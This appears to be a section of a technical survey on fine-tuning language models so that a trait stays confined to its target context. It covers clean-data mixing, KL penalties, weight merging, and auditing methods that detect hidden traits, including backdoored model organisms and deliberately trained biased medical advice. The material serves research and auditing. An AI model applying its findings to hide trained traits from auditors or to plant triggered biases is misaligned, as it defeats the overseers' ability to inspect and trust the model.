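Clean examples can confine more than the developer intended. Dymkiewicz and colleagues showed this with a training set for French and capitals, in which they changed only the clean tenth. The other nine tenths always contained French in capitals under the inoculation prompt.

| Clean answers | French score under a standard prompt | Capitals score |
|---|---|---|
| French, same source as the trait-bearing data | 68.8 | 4.0 |
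| French, general chat from another source | 61.4 | 4.1 |
| French, school mathematics | 63.5 | 4.3 |
| Ordinary answers, same source | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary answers, general chat from another source | 2.3 | 4.6 |

All five sets kept capitals out of ordinary answers. But when the clean answers also lacked French, the model hardly used French under the standard prompt, even though 90% of its training answers were in French. These clean answers differed from the others in both capitals and language, and the model associated both differences with the inoculation prompt. The subject of the clean examples mattered far less, since French answers to mathematics problems preserved French almost as well as closely matched examples did.

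For an Italian-food model, the clean examples therefore have to include everything the developer wants outside the target context. If the Italian answers are friendly and detailed and the clean ones are curt, the model may become curt about everything except food.

The size of the clean set can also affect the wanted trait. Africa and Holmes replaced the inoculation prompt with a new token, a made-up word that users can't type. They first trained the token's meaning on matched pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait, then fine-tuned three models with 27 to 32 billion weights on 5,000 examples. Half of these were clean, drawn from 500 distinct examples that were repeated. This clean set was larger than the one in their version of stratified inoculation, so they also trained stratified models with the larger set.

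In the harmful-advice tasks, the larger set helped preserve the wanted trait, a habit of adding historical background. But when a user typed the English inoculation prompt, the stratified models misbehaved about as often with either set. In one task, extreme-sports advice with a Qwen model, the misalignment rate was 32% after the original stratified training and 0.1% with the new token.

The size of the clean set alone doesn't decide whether a wanted trait survives. In a programming task where the wanted trait was correct code, the larger set raised the success rate from 65.4% to 70.0% in Qwen but lowered it from 67.0% to 63.6% in Gemma and from 60.3% to 56.4% in OLMo. With the new token, OLMo also lost some of its historical background, which appeared in 15% to 49% of its answers, compared with about 50% after stratified inoculation. Models trained on the same clean examples with the English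 prompt or an untrained token didn't have this problem, so some of the wanted trait had become tied to the new token.

Africa and Holmes tried to fix this by putting historical background into both answers of every matched pair, so that it could not distinguish the token's meaning. This backfired, and the models kept less of the background, with rates as low as 16% in OLMo and 52% in Gemma. Matching the examples on a feature is evidently not always a safe way to stop a cue from attaching to it.

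### Trait-bearing examples mislabelled as clean

A developer who sorts real data will sometimes put a trait-bearing example in the clean set. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reversed backdoor dilution by putting trait-bearing answers under the varied prompts, which simulates this mistake. The last column below gives a rough prediction for comparison. It assumes that the trait grows in proportion to the share of trait-bearing answers under those prompts, up to 85.4, the level models reached after training only on trait-bearing answers without inoculation.

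| Share of the clean set mislabelled | Leakage score | Rise | Rise if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.4 | | |
| 5% | 29.7 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 21.4 | 15.8 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 36.5 | 31.5 |

At a 5% error rate, only about a dozen different examples were mislabelled. With repetition, they filled 60 of the 5,000 training positions and raised leakage by a third. The increase was about twice the proportional prediction, perhaps because the model had already learned the trait from thousands of other examples and needed little further training to show it elsewhere. With half of the clean set mislabelled, stratified inoculation leaked more than ordinary inoculation.

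The opposite mistake, leaving clean answers under the inoculation prompt, is the same change as backdoor dilution. It slightly lowers leakage instead of raising it, even though each percentage point of this error affects three times as many training positions. A developer should therefore keep any example that might contain the trait out of the clean set, and repeat the remaining clean examples to make up for the smaller set.

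These errors were random, but a real filter's errors probably won't be. A filter for Italian food would catch an answer that recommends lasagne but could easily miss an answer about cholesterol that praises olive oil from Puglia. Mistakes like that would cluster in the prompts where the preference is most likely to leak.

### Penalties on the model's outputs

Instead of writing clean answers, a developer can penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the fine-tuned model $\pi$ and the original model $\pi_0$ on a prompt $x$:

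$$D(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer $y$ the same probability. The training loss becomes the ordinary loss plus $\beta$ times the divergence, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Penalties and clean examples are closely related. If the original model writes the clean answers, the average loss on them is

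$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]=D(\pi_0\|\pi)+H(\pi_0)$$

The last term is the entropy of the original model's answers, which training can't change. So training on the original model's own answers amounts to a KL penalty with the two models in the opposite order. If a person or another model wrote the answers, the loss instead pulls the model towards that writer's answers, including any quirks of style.

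This may help explain why penalties have sometimes worked better than clean data on the same prompts. In 2025 experiments on a small Qwen model trained to give harmful medical advice, a KL penalty on a few hundred ordinary prompts confined the harm to medicine better than mixing in written answers to those prompts did. But the original model hadn't written those answers, and some were not especially good, so the comparison probably overstates the penalty's advantage.

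Where the developer applies the penalty matters as much as its strength. Suppose the original model shows the trait with probability $p_0$ in the target context, and every training answer there shows it. If the penalty also covers those prompts, the loss for the trait is

$$L(p)=-\log p+\beta\left[p\log\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

and its minimum satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}=\frac{1}{\beta p}$$

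With $p_0=5\%$, the best target rate is above 99.9% for $\beta=0.1$, about 79% for $\beta=0.3$ and about 40% for $\beta=1$. A strong penalty on all prompts therefore weakens the trait where the developer wants it. Applying the penalty only to prompts outside the target context avoids this. The ideal leakage rate is then the original model's rate, whereas clean examples that never show the trait push the rate towards zero, possibly below the original rate.

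Wang and colleagues tested a penalty with $\beta=0.1$ on all the answers in their medical training sets, including the biased ones. They counted a run as successful if the biased answer was common enough with the patient feature and rare enough without it. With the penalty, 9 of 24 settings succeeded, compared with 5 of 24 for plain fine-tuning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models' medical knowledge and general abilities were about the same with either method. By the calculation above, a penalty this weak hardly constrains a binary choice, so stronger or better-targeted penalties might do more.

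Unlike an output penalty on selected prompts, Zhao and colleagues' penalty on the shared prefix doesn't depend on choosing the right prompts.

### The boundary each kind of clean example teaches

The log-odds model used earlier for Mai and Kaczér's experiment, $z=a+bc+dt$, shows why different clean examples leave different gaps. Here $c$ is 1 when the cue is present, and $t$ is 1 when the task is of the trained kind. As before, the trait appears in 95% of answers when both are present, so $a+b+d=3$, and clean examples hold it to at most 0.25% on the prompts they cover, so $z\le-6$ there.

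| Clean examples | What they require | Prompts where the trait may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated chat | $b+d\ge9$ | Those with the cue or the task |
| Same task without the cue | $b\ge9$ | Those with the cue in another task |
| Cue in another task (near misses) | $d\ge9$ | Those with the task but no cue |
| Both of the last two | $b\ge9$ and $d\ge9$ | Neither of these |

Counterfactual examples force the model to rely on the cue. When the cue appears in another task, the trait's log-odds are then $3-d$, where $d$ is the task's contribution. If the task contributes nothing, the trait appears 95% of the time. Near misses leave the reverse gap, so the trait can still appear in the original task without the cue. Only training on both kinds of example forces the model to require both the cue and the task.

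The experiments broadly fit this pattern. Dubiński and colleagues' safe recipes and Clarke and colleagues' clean number lists both included the task without the cue, and both times the trait appeared when other tasks included the cue. Mai and Kaczér's general clean examples left a similar gap, which shrank when they added the cue to the clean data.

An Italian-food model would therefore need both ordinary recommendations on other subjects and food questions that don't ask for a recommendation. But real prompts have more than two features, and the developer may not know which ones the model uses. If all the Italian answers follow one-line questions and all the clean ones follow long questions, the model could use question length as the cue, and neither kind of clean example would correct that.

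## Hidden traces and the cost to answer quality

A model trained to prefer Italian food may answer a tax question in the same words as before and still process the question differently. Leakage rates don't capture this change because they are based only on what the model writes. Researchers can look for it in the model's internal activity, or in the probabilities of words that the model almost never writes. Adding clean examples to the training data reduces some of these traces but can also make the model's ordinary answers worse.

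### Activation differences on unrelated text

As a language model reads a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, at every token. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared these numbers before and after fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary text through both versions of a model and averaged the difference in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens:

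$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_i)-h^{\text{base}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

Here $h_j(x_i)$ is the activation at position $j$ of text $x_i$, the superscripts mark the fine-tuned and original models, and $N$ is 10,000. If fine-tuning changed only how the model handles its training topic, this average should contain no information about that topic.

The training topic was easy to read from the difference. A method called Patchscope inserts the difference into a model's activations during a simple token-repeating prompt and records which tokens the model predicts. For a model that had learned a preference for cats from number lists, the top predictions included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across 33 model organisms, typically 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens at the most revealing position were related to the training topic. Adding the difference to a model's activations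 while it generated text also made its output resemble the training data.

Minder and colleagues then gave these readings to an auditing agent, a language model whose task was to work out what another model had been trained on. The agent found at least the broad topic for 91% of the models when it had the readings and five prompts of its own, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no readings.

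They suspect that the traces come from a theme shared by every training example. If all the training documents are about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, since this doesn't raise the loss on any example. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's along the direction in which the two differ. The loss on the training documents rose in all three models tested. On ordinary text it fell in two of them, so the constant bias had been making those models' predictions worse. In the third, a small Gemma model, the effect on ordinary text was no clearer than for control directions.

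### Traces as clean examples are added

If a shared theme causes the traces, adding text without that theme should reduce them. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 synthetic documents that taught a false fact with 4,000 to 80,000 pieces of ordinary web text, so the trait-bearing share ranged from 91% down to 33%. They did this with three small models and three false facts.

Even the smallest addition of clean examples made the traces much harder to read. At a 50% share, no auditing agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for finding the broad topic. At 33%, steering with the activation difference produced text hardly closer to the training documents than ordinary answers were. In Qwen3 1.7B, however, some tokens related to the false facts remained readable at every ratio.

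In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to the original model's level with even the smallest addition, but the model's belief in the false facts also weakened, so some of the drop in traces may reflect a weaker trait. The other two models lost less of their false beliefs. Every mixture contained all 40,000 trait-bearing documents, so a shortage of them can't explain the drop.

This test is limited because the clean examples and the test texts were both general pretraining text, so training directly penalised the bias on the kind of text where the researchers then looked for it. A trace might still be readable on text closer to the training documents, such as a catalogue of kitchen equipment, much as a cue can bring out misaligned answers that ordinary questions don't.

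Mixing had a less consistent effect on the accuracy of activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Szablewski and colleagues compared eight pairs of their OLMo models with similar target rates, one trained with 50% clean data and one without. Mixing substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy in two pairs, raised it in two and left it essentially unchanged in four.

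Wang and colleagues examined the same eight pairs with Patchscope. The table gives the share of decoded tokens that a judge considered relevant to the trait.

| Trait | Training data | Relevant tokens, unmixed | Relevant tokens, 50% mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian food | Questions and answers | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Italian food | Preference pairs | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Italian food | Documents | 4.6% | 0.3% |
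| Cake facts | Questions and answers | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cake facts | Preference pairs | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Cake facts | Documents | 22.5% | 25.2% |
| Submarines | Questions and answers | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Submarines | Preference pairs | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Only four of the unmixed models had more than a trace of relevant tokens. Mixing in clean data removed nearly all of these tokens in three of the models but none in the fourth, the cake model trained on documents. This is surprising because Minder and colleagues found that mixing worked on data that included cake documents. Their base models and training settings were different, and one of those differences may be the reason.

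The two methods also give different results for the same models. An average over thousands of texts can only show a bias that is present nearly all the time, while an oracle reads the activations for a particular prompt and may detect a fainter one. A low Patchscope reading therefore doesn't mean that the preference has left no trace on unrelated text.

How the trait-bearing examples reach the model seems to matter at least as much as their share. When Szablewski and colleagues added the trait to OLMo's original preference training, the models were usually among the hardest for the oracles to read. They also trained student models on answers written by trait-bearing teachers from another model family. The oracles identified the trait in 16.3% of attempts on these students, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Mixing clean data into the students' training lowered the oracles' accuracy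 by 17.4 points on average when the teacher had learned from questions and answers, but raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had learned from documents.

### Words the model almost never writes

A preference can also survive as a small change in the probability of a word. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained all the weights of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on 200 answers that named a favourite animal, such as a raven or a chub, or showed a similar trait involving emotions. They mixed these with 400 clean "replay" answers, which the original model had written when prompted for numbers, punctuation, mathematical operators and code, so one third of the examples carried the trait.

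They then asked the models to continue lists in six formats that contain no words, and looked for characters that the trained models wrote too often. They found none in 144 tests. The largest differences were about the same size as those between models trained only on replay answers. When they instead gave the trait to the original models through a system prompt, most of the Qwen lists and about half of the Llama lists changed.

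The replay answers can't fully explain why the lists were clean. The preference was also absent in hexadecimal and DNA-like strings, the two of the six formats that were not in the replay data.

Inside the number lists, however, the first fragment of the animal's name ("ch" for "chub") was among the four tokens whose probability had risen most, out of about 150,000 in Qwen's vocabulary. Averaged over four animals, the fragment's log-probability rose by 4.9 in number lists, a factor of about 130. After "The capital of France is", it rose by 2.7, a factor of about 15. The models still wrote numbers because the fragment was so unlikely to begin with that it remained unlikely after the rise.

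Kim and Choi trace this to the network's late layers. Training on "My favorite animal is the chub" strengthens the fragment wherever the internal state resembles the state just before the animal's name. The internal state at every position in every text resembles that state slightly, so training strengthens the fragment everywhere. Across 29 new contexts, those with more resemblance before training tended to show larger increases, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 in the two models.

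The training loss gives one reason why clean number lists don't remove this effect. If a wrong token has probability $p$ and training multiplies it by $k$, the loss on the correct token rises by

$$\log\frac{1-p}{1-kp}\approx(k-1)p$$

as long as $kp$ is small. Suppose that "ch" originally had a probability of one in a billion at some point in a number list. Multiplying it by 130 adds about 0.0000001 to the loss, so a clean example provides almost no pressure to reverse the change. The same would apply to "risotto" in an answer about tax law.

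When Kim and Choi blocked every token in a format's vocabulary, the name of the trained trait appeared unusually often in 78 of 96 tests with Qwen and 58 of 96 with Llama. When they blocked both the digits and the name, the model trained on the "chub" trait wrote "ch" and "chum". Blocking these tokens makes the requested task impossible, so a user would rarely see the effect.

It is also doubtful that the raised fragment reflects a preference. Models raised an animal's name by about the same amount whether they were trained to like it, dislike it or merely mention it, and whether the context was about liking or disliking. The trace is a more reliable sign of the word in the training data than of the attitude towards it.

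### Making a hidden preference easier to find

In Talaei and colleagues' method, the auditor copies a suspect model's behaviour into a short prefix for the original model. The auditor freezes the original model's weights and places the prefix, a sequence of learned keys and values, in front of every prompt. Training adjusts the prefix until the original model's token probabilities match the suspect's as closely as possible on 5,000 ordinary instructions. The auditor needs access to both models but doesn't need to know what the preference is about.

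They tried this on the Fanta and owl models taken from the stage of training where the preference was clear and leakage was near zero. An auditing agent questioned each model in 30 separate sessions. The table gives the share of sessions in which the agent found the preference.

| Model questioned | Fanta | Owl |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 33% | 37% |
| Copy in a 16-position prefix | 100% | 70% |
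| Copy in a LoRA adapter | 47% | 10% |
| Copy in all the weights | 47% | 17% |

A small prefix can't reproduce everything that training changed, so it should keep the strongest consistent pattern, here the preference. According to Talaei and colleagues, the larger copies had enough capacity to also reproduce the suspect model's tendency not to mention Fanta when the subject was something else. Prefixes of 16 positions worked better than those of 4 or 64, which fits this account. Preferences in a Qwen model were harder to find, but the prefix still raised detection from 8% to 47% for Fanta and from 12% to 40% for the owl.

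The method may suit these models unusually well, because a system prompt created the preference in the teacher, and a system prompt also acts on later text through keys and values. Talaei and colleagues expect weaker results when training spreads a trait over many internal patterns. They also trained the suspect models without clean examples, so the experiment doesn't test whether mixing them in would defeat the method. Later training on unrelated mathematics did not defeat it. The owl preference stayed almost unchanged, at 92% instead of 94%, and an agent questioning the prefix copy still found the preference in 28 of 30 sessions.

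Perplexity differencing is a simpler way to search for hidden traits. A text's perplexity under a model is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens. A tester has the fine-tuned model continue about 10,000 three-token openings from general text or code. The tester then ranks the continuations by how much more likely they are under the fine-tuned model than under a reference model, and reads the top-ranked ones.

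In tests from 2026 on 76 published model organisms, the top 100 continuations revealed the trained behaviour in the vast majority, including several backdoored models whose secret phrase was absent from the openings. A reference model from an unrelated family worked nearly as well as the original. The organisms were trained with many recipes, so the tests don't isolate the effect of the mixing ratio. But they show why asking 1,000 general questions once each can be a weak test, since a behaviour that appears in one of every 2,000 continuations can still reach the top of a ranked list of 10,000.

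The method can also miss a trait. In a model that had acquired a preference for cats from number lists, cats came up no more often than usual, although one highly ranked continuation did mention them. Activation differences easily revealed the preference in the same kind of model.

### Chat mixing and ordinary answers

Narrow training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to its trait. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that many published model organisms follow instructions less well than the models they came from and have less consistent preferences. Standard knowledge tests often miss this damage. In one group of Qwen models trained on synthetic documents, 15.2% of 18,584 answers mentioned a fictional AI model or laboratory from those documents. In 41% of a sample of these answers, the mention had no connection to the question. If that sample is representative, about 6% of all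 the answers contained an irrelevant mention.

In seven of the eight pairs of OLMo models, the model trained with ordinary chat data mixed in scored lower on answer quality than the one trained without it. Wang and colleagues measured this with MT-Bench, where a judge rates answers to 80 questions out of ten. Over all eight pairs, the mixed models scored an average of 0.56 points lower. The original model scored 5.34, while the Italian-food model trained on questions and answers scored 4.56 without the chat data and 3.79 with it.

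The duplicates in the chat dataset may have contributed to this, but the score of the Italian-food model trained on documents fell even more, from 4.84 to 3.67, and its clean data was web text from another source. Each score has a margin of error of about half a point, so the smaller differences mean little. The Italian-food model that learned its preference during OLMo's original preference training scored 5.16, and only 0.5% of its decoded tokens were relevant. A model trained on a low share of trait-bearing examples can therefore still answer well when the rest of the data is the broad mixture its developers had already chosen.

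The medical models provide a closer look at reasoning style. Wang and colleagues had each model and its original solve the same school mathematics problems step by step. A judge saw some labelled solutions by both and guessed which model had written each of 100 others. If $d$ is the judge's accuracy, the score for natural reasoning is

$$\min\big(2(1-d),\,1\big)$$

so it is 1 when the judge can only guess and 0 when it is always right. The table compares models trained on medical data alone with models trained on equal amounts of medical data and chat. It also gives the number of runs that tied the bias successfully to the right patients.

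| Bias | Training method | Reasoning score, without / with chat | Successful runs, without / with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, aggressive treatment | Supervised | 0.950 / 0.804 | 9 / 3 of 36 |
| Young, aggressive treatment | Preference pairs | 0.970 / 0.884 | 8 / 10 of 36 |
| Asian, low dose | Supervised | 0.914 / 0.759 | 7 / 3 of 18 |
| Asian, low dose | Preference pairs | 0.953 / 0.887 | 14 / 13 of 18 |
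| Woman, rheumatoid arthritis | Supervised | 0.942 / 0.785 | 8 / 7 of 18 |
| Woman, rheumatoid arthritis | Preference pairs | 0.963 / 0.935 | 12 / 11 of 18 |

Chat mixing lowered the reasoning score in all six comparisons, by 0.028 to 0.157. The change was fairly subtle, since even the largest drop means the judge was right about 61% of the time instead of 53%. Mixing also reduced the number of successful runs from 24 to 13 out of 72 with supervised fine-tuning, but the total stayed at 34 with preference pairs.

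The chat data caused the change in style. Models trained on chat data alone, with no medical questions, scored 0.855 with preference pairs and 0.813 with supervised fine-tuning. The main chat dataset, which is heavily formatted, raised the share of solutions with bullet points from 1.5% in the original model to 11.1%. A second chat dataset, with plainer answers, halved the average number of lines instead.

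Mixing in chat data also helped preserve medical accuracy when models learned the arthritis bias through supervised fine-tuning. Models trained with chat data kept 96% of the original model's accuracy, compared with 79% for those trained without it. There was no such gain for the age bias.

Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to do so, while Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the trait. The two groups were solving different problems. Minder and colleagues wanted to remove strong traces. In the medical models, however, at most about 1% of decoded tokens related to the bias even without chat data, so mixing had almost nothing to remove and only its drawbacks were visible.

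The medical models may have had so few traces because their trained answers were short. Their loss covered only the chosen option, whereas a synthetic document about cakes has hundreds of tokens that are easier to predict if the activations already lean towards cakes. Models from the published Pando suite, trained to give yes-or-no advice on buying cars, fit this explanation. Without clean data, fewer than 3% of their decoded tokens were relevant on average. Versions with chat or web text mixed in had about as few, but the judge recognised 96% to 99% of their solutions, compared with about 77% for the unmixed versions.

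It therefore makes sense to measure the traces in an Italian-food model before adding clean data to remove them. If clean data is needed anyway to confine the trait, answers written by the original model, like Kim and Choi's replay answers, should change the model's style less than answers from another source.

### Merging back toward the original weights

Weight merging reduces the side effects of training without any clean data. If $W_0$ contains the original weights and $W_1$ the trained ones, the merged weights are

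$$W_q=(1-q)W_0+qW_1$$

The model keeps the whole trained change at $q=1$ and is the original model at $q=0$. With a LoRA adapter, a developer only has to multiply $\alpha$ by $q$, so trying several values is easy.

Wang and colleagues tried this on a model trained with preference pairs to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients. The target rate was 72% with the full change and 74% to 76% after merging with $q$ as low as 0.8, a difference well within noise. When $q$ was 0.6 or less, the rate fell below the 60% they required. As $q$ decreased, medical accuracy rose from 82% to as much as 97% of the original model's, and the reasoning score rose from 0.91 to 1.0. For the other two biases, the target rate held steady until $q$ fell below about 0.6.

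Merged models had the highest average score across all quality measures for every bias, but their advantage over unmerged models trained the same way was small (0.970 versus 0.958 for the age bias, and smaller for the others). Merging can also remove too much of the trait. Only 58 of 315 merged models met the standard for a successful run, compared with 34 of 72 unmerged ones.

Merging is better understood as a controlled way to weaken a trait than as a way to confine it to its target context. The age model's rate of aggressive recommendations for other patients stayed the same down to $q=0.8$. Merging could still look selective in percentages, because the same change in odds can reduce a low rate by a larger proportion than a high one. Suppose training raised the trait's rate from 5% to 95% on food questions and from 0.01% to 3.5% on other questions. If merging at $q=0.8$ kept 80% of the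 rise in log-odds in both contexts, the target rate would fall to 85% and the leakage rate to 1.1%.

Keeping a model close to its original weights during training can strengthen a hidden preference. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with a rank-1 adapter. With 10,000 lists, a student with a rank-256 adapter barely learned the preference, but when the researchers penalised the size of the weight change, it learned the preference about as well as a student with a rank-8 adapter and no penalty.

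These results use the learning rate and penalty that gave the strongest preference, so they show how large the effect can be rather than how large it usually is. The effect may occur because a limited change favours simple solutions, and a general liking for cats is a simpler way to fit the lists than many small adjustments to particular numbers.

Feng and colleagues also found that direct questions can miss most of the transferred preference. When asked to name a favourite animal in one word, many students answered "Qwen", the name of the model, but mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in stories and other everyday answers. Similarly, a model that had picked up a preference for Italian food could pass a test that asks for its favourite cuisine and still set most of its short stories in a trattoria.
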